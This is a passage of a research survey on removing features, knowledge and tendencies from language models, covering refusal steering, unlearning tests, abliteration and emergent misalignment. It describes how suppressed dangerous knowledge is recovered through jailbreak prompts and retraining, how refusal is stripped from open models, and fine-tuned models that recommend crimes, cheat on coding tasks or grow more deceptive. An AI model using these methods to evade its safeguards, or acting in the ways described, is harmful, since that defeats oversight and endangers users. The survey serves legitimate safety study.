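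The table gives the results on the balanced set, in percent. An ideal classifier would score 100 for profession and 50 for gender. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst-scoring of the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced set | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
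| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on the balanced set, even though it used no examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on misleading data probably worked because the classifier no longer had access to most of the signs of gender and had to rely on signs of profession.

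Features that people chose by hand gave the same accuracy for profession as 55 features chosen by their measured effect on the balanced set, and a higher accuracy for the worst group. This is encouraging for the plan to list and remove features, because the researchers could see from the features that gender was the problem, without needing to know it in advance.

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. That comparison might turn out differently now, given Arora and colleagues' results and newer ways to describe neurons. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), repeating the SHIFT experiment with a dictionary specialised for rare concepts raised accuracy for the worst group by 12.5% compared with a general dictionary.

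The task suited the method. The classifier was trained for a single task, so the researchers had only 67 features to read and did not have to preserve any other ability. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of passages. It would be much harder to correct a classifier that is supposed to judge whether statements are true but has learned to judge whether experts believe them. The features for "true" and "experts believe this" would activate on nearly the same passages, and a reviewer might not be able to tell which ones to remove.

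SHIFT also shows only that the classifier stopped using gender. Pythia-70M could still have represented gender in other features that the classifier didn't rely on.

### Making a model refuse more often

Changing one feature can damage many of a chatbot's abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, better at refusing harmful requests by turning a feature up. Clamping uses the same formula to turn a feature up as to remove one.

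The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on two or more tokens of its refusal. The researchers clamped candidates from this set to a value of 12 and counted how often the model refused a sample of other prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect, so they used it in the main experiments, clamped to 10 or 12.

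The results are percentages. Wild Guard is a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of which imitate real jailbreaks. Crescendo is a jailbreak that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Measure | No change | Safety instruction in the prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
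| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Some extra refusals of harmless prompts are expected, but the fall in general ability is more surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model got more benchmark questions wrong, even in mathematics, and found no cases of it refusing one. It also became much more likely to choose option C on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so at the higher setting the model had lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

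The damage seems to come from this kind of steering in general, rather than from refusal features that also serve other important functions. To test this, the researchers turned up a feature for Western philosophy, which could reduce accuracy even more. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern: its refusal rate on harmful Wild Guard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

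O'Brien and colleagues don't know why this happens. One plausible reason is that clamping a feature at a high value adds a large vector to every token, including tokens where the feature would normally be off, which produces activations unlike any in the model's training. Ablation adds no such vector where a feature is inactive, so these results are weaker evidence against removing features than against amplifying them. The researchers used only a small dictionary. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe.

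A safety instruction in the prompt reduced successful Crescendo attacks slightly more than clamping at 12, and it hardly changed benchmark scores. Steering worked much better than the instruction on single harmful prompts. But a developer deciding whether to use steering should compare it with this simple alternative as well as with doing nothing.

### Removing toxic language

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared ablation with stronger interventions on the same features. They ran a list of profane and insulting words through dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and kept three to eight relevant features at each layer they studied. They then had the models continue 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and scored the results with an automated detector.

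Ablating the features reduced the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. An existing training method did better on both models. To get larger reductions, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of a toxic feature's direction from every token:

x′ = x − αd

They set α to between 0.5 and 2.5 times the feature's highest strength on the dictionary's training data. This goes well beyond removing the feature. If a feature has a strength of 3 on some token and its maximum is 10, ablation subtracts 3, but steering at twice the maximum subtracts 20, which leaves the activation pointing strongly away from toxicity.

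Steering with the best feature at two or more times the maximum brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but from 1.5 times upwards almost none of its text was fluent. Gemma did much better. Its toxicity fell as low as 0.11, and its text stayed about as fluent as before. Goyal and colleagues also tried steering only on prompts or tokens where a toxic feature was active. For GPT-2, this preserved more fluency but reduced toxicity less.

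The models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed stable throughout. For GPT-2, this is limited evidence that removing features did no other damage. Such benchmarks usually compare the probabilities a model gives to a few ready-made answers, so a model can keep its score while losing the ability to write a coherent sentence. GPT-2 Small is also a weak model, so its scores have little room to fall. Developers who remove a feature should therefore check the model's free writing as well as its benchmark scores.

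Goyal and colleagues also compared two dictionaries for Gemma, with about 16,000 and 65,000 items, and found that feature splitting in the larger one made the intervention less effective.

### Choosing features more carefully

The jailbreak defence from Assogba and colleagues, which did better than ordinary steering directions, shows that choosing features carefully can reduce these side effects. They placed harmful requests, word for word, inside jailbreak prompts and compared the dictionary features on the words of each request with and without the jailbreak. Since the words were the same, any difference had to come from the jailbreak.

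With at least 65,000 features to test, some would differ by chance, so the researchers used a statistical test that corrects for this. They also discarded features that changed in more than 95% of the examples, because those probably reflected the general format of the prompts. They ranked the rest by how consistently they changed and shifted the top ones back towards their values without the jailbreak. Good results often required shifting tens to hundreds of features, which suggests that a jailbreak doesn't work through a single feature.

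This defence could make all four models much safer with almost no change in MMLU accuracy. It also worked on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out when choosing the features. But the models became worse at following instructions, roughly in proportion to how much safer they became. This may be hard to avoid, because a jailbreak is often a set of instructions, such as to play a character who answers everything, and a model that resists it is following instructions less faithfully.

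Another way to limit the damage is to remove the feature during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to work without it. A later section covers this method.

### Removing a single fact

The experiments so far changed tendencies rather than removing knowledge. For most of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap traced, removing the fact meant switching off between 44 and 273 neurons. According to 新智元, the probability of the right answer fell gradually as the researchers switched off more neurons, so no single neuron held a fact.

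Even 273 neurons is a tiny share of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons. But a dangerous subject contains many facts. If a developer wanted to remove 1,000 facts and each used its own set of neurons, the total would be between 44,000 and 273,000, or 10% to 60% of the model's neurons. In practice the sets would overlap, so the total would be smaller, but many of the neurons would then serve several facts, possibly including harmless ones.

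One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. After the researchers switched off the neurons involved in recalling this, the model answered with Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the correct author but apparently still had enough related information to produce a plausible substitute. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of the false statements language models make may arise in the same way, when a model lacks a fact and gives a plausible answer instead.

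A model that has lost some knowledge of dangerous chemicals might confidently give a wrong answer to a question about storing them safely, when "I don't know" would be a much better answer. An accuracy score would not reveal this side effect.

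## Testing whether removed knowledge is gone

When a model names Borges instead of García Márquez, its knowledge of the right author may have been deleted from its weights, or it may only be suppressed, meaning still stored there but not expressed. The difference matters for safety because someone may find a way to recover suppressed knowledge.

Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, which means training or editing a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge. A common test is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option questions used as an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Unlearning looks successful if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, while scores on other subjects stay about the same.

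### Why a low score is not enough

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of deletion. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the model learned that instead. If unlearning really deletes the fact, the final weights should be no different in the two worlds, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

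I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

A model can score very low and still be far from meeting this definition. If a developer trains the model to always give the wrong year, its score on two-option questions falls to 0%, but its answers still depend entirely on the correct year. A model that had lost the facts and guessed would average 50%. In a four-option test, a score near 25% might come from a model that lacks the knowledge, or from one that works out the answer and then fails to choose it.

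Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a large model, because that would require training many copies on different versions of the facts. Researchers instead try to recover the knowledge from the model. Recovering it shows that it was still there, but failing to recover it doesn't show that it is gone, because the test may have been too weak.

### Asking in a different way

The easiest way to check whether knowledge is gone is to ask about it in different ways. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study that did this. Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but the researchers could still get it to remember by varying the questions and using strategic prompts.

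*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, gives results for six unlearning methods tested on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented people. For the four methods that retrain the model, prompts written to get around the unlearning obtained the target information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts. The same prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time on a model without unlearning, so the best of the four methods prevented only about one leak in six.

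The results depended heavily on the form of the question. Multiple-choice prompts had success rates between 45% and 70%, while prompts in seven languages other than English succeeded in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. The low rate in other languages may not mean the knowledge was gone, because TOFU's facts are in English and the original model may not have been able to give them in those languages either.

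A model can also lose the ability to recall an answer but keep the ability to recognise it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a training objective that makes the right answer less likely as the next token. This training was extremely good at stopping the model from producing dangerous answers, but the model could still pick them out of a list. A developer who tested the model only with open-ended questions would have thought the knowledge was gone.

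Rewording prompts cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a well-known unlearning method. It held up well against many automated jailbreaks, but people got past it with prompts they wrote by hand.

### Testing related abilities

Researchers can also test whether a model still uses the knowledge for other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) does this with languages in Google's Gemma 3. The researchers looked for dictionary features specific to one language, suppressed them, and measured how well the model could write, understand and translate that language.

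Ablating a single French feature stopped the model from writing French. But the model still understood French, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was unaffected. So the feature controlled whether the model produced French, and the knowledge needed to understand French was somewhere else. A test that only asked the model to write in French would have wrongly suggested that this knowledge was gone.

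This kind of ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so it could not have deleted French in the strict sense. More interestingly, the model could still use its French while the ablation was in place. But the ablation removed only one feature, and feature splitting and absorption show that a dictionary can spread a concept over many. Ablating all the features related to French might well have damaged comprehension too, but it might also have damaged many other abilities.

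The equivalent for dangerous knowledge would be a model that no longer writes about a harmful procedure but can still follow and correct someone else's account of it, so a developer would need to test both abilities. But the ablation worked if the developer only wanted a model that doesn't write French.

Researchers have targeted hazardous knowledge with dictionary features since 2024, when Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make two small Gemma models fail WMDP's biology questions. Setting biology features to zero did little, so they had to set them to negative values. Doing this to a single feature could make a model fail some of the questions with few side effects outside biology. Changing many features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were similar to RMU's or worse.

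Later results were more encouraging. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) clamped features only under certain conditions. This made a model worse at answering harmful questions while preserving its performance on harmless ones, and they write that the result renews optimism about the approach. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues also see a role for dictionaries, because the usual training-based methods need a lot of computation, are hard to tune and are vulnerable to relearning.

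If a model gives fewer correct answers to harmful questions, the knowledge behind those answers may have been deleted or only suppressed. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that suppressed behaviour could return even while the features stayed at or near their clamped values.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

If a model works out the right answer but doesn't give it, researchers may be able to find the answer in its internals, for example by training a probe on the activations. But a probe can miss knowledge that is still in the model, as the case of RMU shows.

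RMU trains a model on some dangerous text and some harmless text, and minimises a loss of the form

L = ‖a − cu‖² + α‖b − b₀‖²

Here a is the model's activation at a chosen layer on dangerous text, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c is a large number. On harmless text, b is the model's activation and b₀ is the original model's activation. α sets the balance between the two terms. The loss is low when the activation is meaningless on dangerous text and unchanged on harmless text.

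A model can meet RMU's training objective by learning to detect dangerous text and overwrite its own activations, without losing any facts. A probe trained on the overwritten activations will find very little, and Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models do fail to reach high accuracy. But jailbreaking these models still recovers the knowledge, so it must still be in the weights.

Researchers can also test unlearning by examining the weights themselves. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues) proposes translating parts of a model's weights into words from its vocabulary to see which concepts they encode. Researchers can then check whether unlearning has changed the parts that encode the unwanted concept.

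In their November 2026 study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap combined several kinds of evidence from inside publicly available models that other researchers had trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 WMDP questions about cybersecurity. On the usual test, in which a model picks A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

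Some of this could be guessing. A model with no relevant knowledge would rank the correct answer first about a quarter of the time, and more often if the wording hints at the answer. Sondej and Yang found signs of such hints in the same set of questions. Among the questions where retraining an unlearned model improved its accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. The nine models that did not pass the ranking test may also still contain the knowledge, hidden in a way that affects the ranking too.

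Shone and Dunlap compared the unlearned models with the originals. In several, changes to a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons accounted for some of the missing answers. These changes were probably too few to have deleted the knowledge behind those answers, because removing even a single fact usually takes changes to dozens or hundreds of neurons.

They found that knowledge remained hidden in the models in two main ways. In some models, unlearning had created something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the model's internal calculations. The methods that did best on the usual test, meaning those with the lowest scores, seem to work this way, so their scores depend on the model recognising the subject.

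For two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disruption shifts the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing this shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. The answers that didn't come back may have been deleted, so these methods could combine disruption with deletion.

Other methods suppress the right answer near the model's output, after the model seems to have reached it partway through its layers. These methods include NPO, SimNPO, TAR and gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text. The change involves a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times as strong, or up to hundreds of times with TAR.

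These results give a reason for listing a network's neurons, even though they are discouraging for removal. Researchers could see what unlearning had done by examining the neurons, but not from the test scores.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

A stronger test is to fine-tune the unlearned model and see whether the knowledge comes back. But if researchers fine-tune it on the facts they are about to test, it may learn them again. They could measure how quickly accuracy recovers, but it isn't clear whether recovery after 100 training steps, for example, would show that the facts were there all along.

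Deeb and Roger solve this by randomly splitting the unlearned facts into two groups, T and V. They retrain the model on T and test it only on V. They choose independent facts, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. For example, knowing the year of one historical event barely helps in guessing the exact year of another.

Retraining on T therefore cannot teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency to hold back answers of this kind, retraining on T may undo that tendency for V as well. The expected results are:

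| What unlearning did | Effect of retraining on T | Accuracy on V |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the facts | The model starts giving its stored answers again | Rises towards its original level |
| Deleted the facts | The model learns the facts in T | Stays close to guessing |

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. One set of questions covered the years of major 20th-century events, another came from MMLU, and a third was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each set had five groups of 157 questions, with four groups used as T and the fifth as V.

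The study tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to predict unwanted text badly while staying good at other text. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other subjects, because a badly damaged model would be useless. The unlearning used plain text and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format.

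RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy substantially at first, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned to near its original level in every case. Deeb and Roger measure this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

They retrain both models on T before measuring, so that the comparison accounts for any improvement from practice with the question format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every set of facts that the model had learned in its original training.

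The 88% includes answers that a model would get right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 75% and the unlearned one 66%, which gives a recovery rate of 88%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 33%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model has recovered 41 of 50 percentage points, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

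Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one test, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%. After retraining, its accuracy on the historical dates was still high.

### Checking the test itself

The retraining test would be useless if it always indicated suppression. Deeb and Roger's fourth set of questions suggests that it doesn't. They invented names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then tried to remove them. As a control, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never been fine-tuned on these birth years. Its accuracy on V never rose above 31.2%, so retraining on some birth years did little to help with the others.

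The recovery rate for birthdays was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing accounts for most of that, so these methods seem to have deleted nearly all of the invented facts. The recovery rate was still high after RMU.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but their result raises doubts about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether a method can remove them. A method could pass such a test and still fail to remove knowledge from the original training. This makes the leaks in the Microsoft study more worrying, because the leaked facts may have been easier to remove.

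Deeb and Roger also checked the test by hiding facts on purpose. They taught a model a set of birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then trained it to unlearn some of the birthdays while allowing only the second half to change, so the first half still had to contain the knowledge. After this, the model's accuracy was 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82% on the ones it was supposed to keep. Retraining on T quickly returned its accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. The test could therefore detect suppression even when the training had suppressed only particular people's birthdays, not birthdays in general.

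A low score after retraining does not prove that the knowledge was deleted. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining might uncover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used for skills such as programming, because practising half of a skill usually improves the other half. Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers are more like skills than independent facts.

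### Removing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for these failures and a method that does much better on the same kind of test. They argue that ordinary unlearning mostly damages general concepts that dangerous and harmless knowledge share. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has forgotten that fact, or because it has become worse at handling capitals in general. When they calculated the changes that would make a model unlearn this fact, those changes affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

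This would explain why retraining on different facts restores the missing ones. Facts about the same subject rely on the same general concepts, so retraining on some of them repairs those concepts and makes the other facts usable again. Sondej and Yang also found that they could predict how well unlearning would withstand retraining from how much it disrupted the rest of the model. Changes made before the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1% tended to survive retraining, while later changes usually didn't.

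Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to leave the shared concepts alone. When a model trains on a piece of text, the change to a weight matrix is proportional to

g aᵀ

where a is the activation entering that part of the network and g is the gradient, which records how a small change in each output would affect the loss. CIR removes the most common directions from both a and g before calculating the change. For the activation, the calculation is

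a′ = a − (a·m)m

a″ = a′ − (a′·p₁)p₁ − … − (a′·pₖ)pₖ

Here m is the direction of the average activation, and p₁ to pₖ are the directions along which activations vary most. Sondej and Yang remove 24 such directions from activations and 36 from gradients. Developers can use the same projection to remove a concept from a model, but here it removes shared concepts from the training signal and leaves them in the model.

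Suppose, for example, that an activation has three numbers, which stand for capital cities in general, France and Spain. The activation is (2, 1, 0) for the French fact and (2, 0, 1) for the Spanish one. A change based on the French activation affects any activation in proportion to the dot product of the two, which is 5 for the French fact and 4 for the Spanish one. The change therefore damages the Spanish fact 80% as much as the French one. If CIR first removes the shared number, the French activation becomes (0, 1, 0). The dot products are then 1 and 0, so the Spanish fact is not damaged.

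Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with selected WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the rest. They compared CIR with gradient difference and with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text.

On the biology questions, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with Circuit Breakers, the better of the two alternatives. On the cybersecurity questions, it was 30 times as large. CIR also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the other methods raise it by up to 3%, because at 0.1% neither had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

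The factors of 80 and 30 are large partly because the other methods had almost no lasting effect. CIR itself did well but probably did not delete the knowledge completely. With a simpler version that did not also train on harmless text, accuracy after retraining was 51% for biology and 41% for cybersecurity, compared with 25% for guessing. The full version did better. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the remaining accuracy comes from easily guessed questions.

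It is also unclear how well the method would work for a whole subject. The tests covered fewer than 350 questions, and making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean removing far more facts. The computing time looks manageable, since at under three seconds of GPU time per fact, a million facts would take less than 35 days on one GPU. It may be harder to keep the damage small when so many changes add up.

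Other researchers should also try to break a new removal method, since earlier methods did not work as well as promised. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed specifically to resist fine-tuning. After a thorough search for good training settings, they got the accuracy of a model treated with RepNoise as high as the original model's after the same retraining.

If CIR holds up, it will show that developers can remove much of a model's knowledge without first listing its features. CIR needs examples of the unwanted facts, but it never identifies or labels a harmful feature. It assumes that whatever many texts have in common is not the harmful part.

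### When suppression is still useful

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making dangerous information sufficiently hard to get could be enough for safety, even without deleting it. Someone using a chatbot through a company's website can write prompts but cannot retrain the model or alter its activations. If that person asks a few questions, gets useless answers and gives up, it makes no difference whether the knowledge was suppressed or deleted.

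This is a reasonable case for using suppression against casual misuse, but the Microsoft study suggests that some methods don't protect even against that. Developers are also likely to overestimate how well suppression works, because they can test it only against the jailbreaks they know about. Deeb and Roger prefer deletion partly because it would protect against undiscovered jailbreaks.

Suppression is much weaker protection when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then retrain the model, and one skilled person could share the result with people who could not have done so themselves. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers who propose an unlearning method state whether it is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access. If the goal is removal, they recommend that the researchers test the method against attempts to recover the information.

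## Removing deception and other unwanted tendencies

A tendency concerns how a model uses the information it has learned. A model that lies to its users and a model that warns them about scams may contain the same information about lying, and the second needs it to recognize scams.

Tendencies are in one respect easier to deal with than knowledge, because developers don't need to delete anything as long as the model stops using what it knows to mislead people. But a tendency can also come back without new information, since a model that can keep track of what people believe has most of what it needs to come up with a useful lie. A model that has truly lost the genetic sequence of a virus can't recover it just by thinking harder.

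Tendencies are also harder to measure, because there is no set of correct answers to score against. Researchers count how often a model misbehaves on a set of prompts, so the result depends on which prompts they use and on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The tendency that people have most often removed so far is a safeguard, the refusal of requests. "Abliterated" models are open models from which someone has removed the direction for refusal, so that they agree to almost any task. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names on the sharing site Hugging Face, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Abliteration works because refusal depends heavily on a single direction. Refusal may be unusually simple, though, since developers train it deliberately and it comes down to one choice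 per request.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned each of several copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 questions with wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, then gave the copies 44 prompts on other subjects. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

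To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for its middle layer. They averaged each feature's strength over the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 candidates whose strength had risen. They then steered the original model with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

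The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, including long sarcastic passages of bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

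The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones, from its original training text. Fine-tuning it on wrong answers about cars strengthens a nasty character, because that is one way to make such answers more likely. The same character also recommends robbing banks, so the fine-tuned model does too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four open models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering the other way brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

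This is encouraging for the plan to remove harmful features, because a tendency that affected many subjects depended on a few directions that researchers could find and label. But a feature that comes from stories about villains is presumably also useful for reading and writing such stories. Anthropic has described a related problem in one of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The model internally conflated roleplay with deception, so removing what looked like a deception feature could make it bad at playing a part.

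There is also no single feature for misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in copies trained on obviously wrong advice than in copies trained on subtly wrong advice, and the former gave more absurd answers. Removing just the top feature would therefore solve only part of the problem.

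The toxic persona feature is perhaps more useful as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues mixed varying amounts of wrong answers into correct training data. The feature grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the answers were wrong, but their tests detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

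Fine-tuning reversed the damage without using any features. Training a model that had become misaligned through insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but left it more likely to keep writing insecure code than training on secure code did. The health data seems to have mainly suppressed the broader misbehaviour.

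Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could spot it without much sampling, and a short round of fine-tuning had caused it.

### Fine-tuning reuses old neurons

The persona explanation implies that fine-tuning mostly redirects mechanisms the model already has. Shone and Dunlap looked for this directly, using the neuron-by-neuron comparison from their audit of fine-tuned adapters. They applied it to models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors or emergent misalignment, and to cases of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. They found that fine-tuning reuses neurons for functions they had acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

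This reuse helps an auditor, but it makes removal harder. Suppose a neuron helps a model write convincing dialogue for a con artist, and fine-tuning makes the model use the same neuron when advising customers. Setting the neuron to zero would stop both uses. The developer wants to undo the change in when the neuron fires, but a list of neurons and their meanings doesn't record that change. If the developer still has the original weights, restoring them may be simpler than removing anything.

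### Keeping a tendency from forming

If fine-tuning works by strengthening a few known directions, developers could try to prevent that. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced a method for this called concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for directions that represent unwanted concepts and project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. Afterwards they run the model without the projection. In their experiments, this made emergent misalignment much rarer.

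The method works through the gradient, which tells training how to adjust each number. Let d be the unwanted direction, with length 1, and let g be the gradient just after the projection. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is then

g′ = g − (g·d)d

which has no component along d. If d is (1, 0) and g is (3, 2), the earlier layers receive (0, 2). Training gains nothing by strengthening the unwanted direction, so it has to improve at the task in some other way. The concept itself can survive, because nothing pushes the model to unlearn it either.

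Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. They then compared the two models in a dictionary for layer 20 and picked 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one. Finally, they went back to the original model and repeated the fine-tuning with an extra term in the loss:

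L = L_task + λ · average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's strength in the model being trained, z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original on the same text, and the sum runs over the chosen features. For features that misalignment weakens, the difference is z₀ − z instead. If a feature that misalignment strengthens has a strength of 2 in the original and 5 in the model being trained, it adds 9 to the sum. If its strength falls to 1, it adds nothing. A feature that fires equally strongly in both models when a villain speaks also adds nothing, so the model can keep using the concept as before without penalty.

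With λ at 1,000, the misalignment rate fell from 40% to 21%, with almost no loss of coherence. At 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked much better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its normal level.

Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when the bad advice was about other subjects. Across six kinds of training data, one setting cut misalignment by 93% on average and made the models only about 4% worse at their assigned task, which was to give bad advice. The models still gave bad legal advice, for instance, but did not become malicious in general. Penalising random features did not help.

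Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with four alternatives, including steering during training and a general penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, and found that theirs better balanced safety with performance on the assigned task. They did not compare it with the approach that did best overall in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). That approach mixes safety examples into the training data, choosing those with the largest gap between how well an aligned model and a misaligned model predict them. It needs no list of features, so it would be a natural comparison.

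All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. They tested three explanations:

| Possible reason for the return | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary no longer fits the model | Measure its reconstruction error during the longer training | It still reconstructs activations well |
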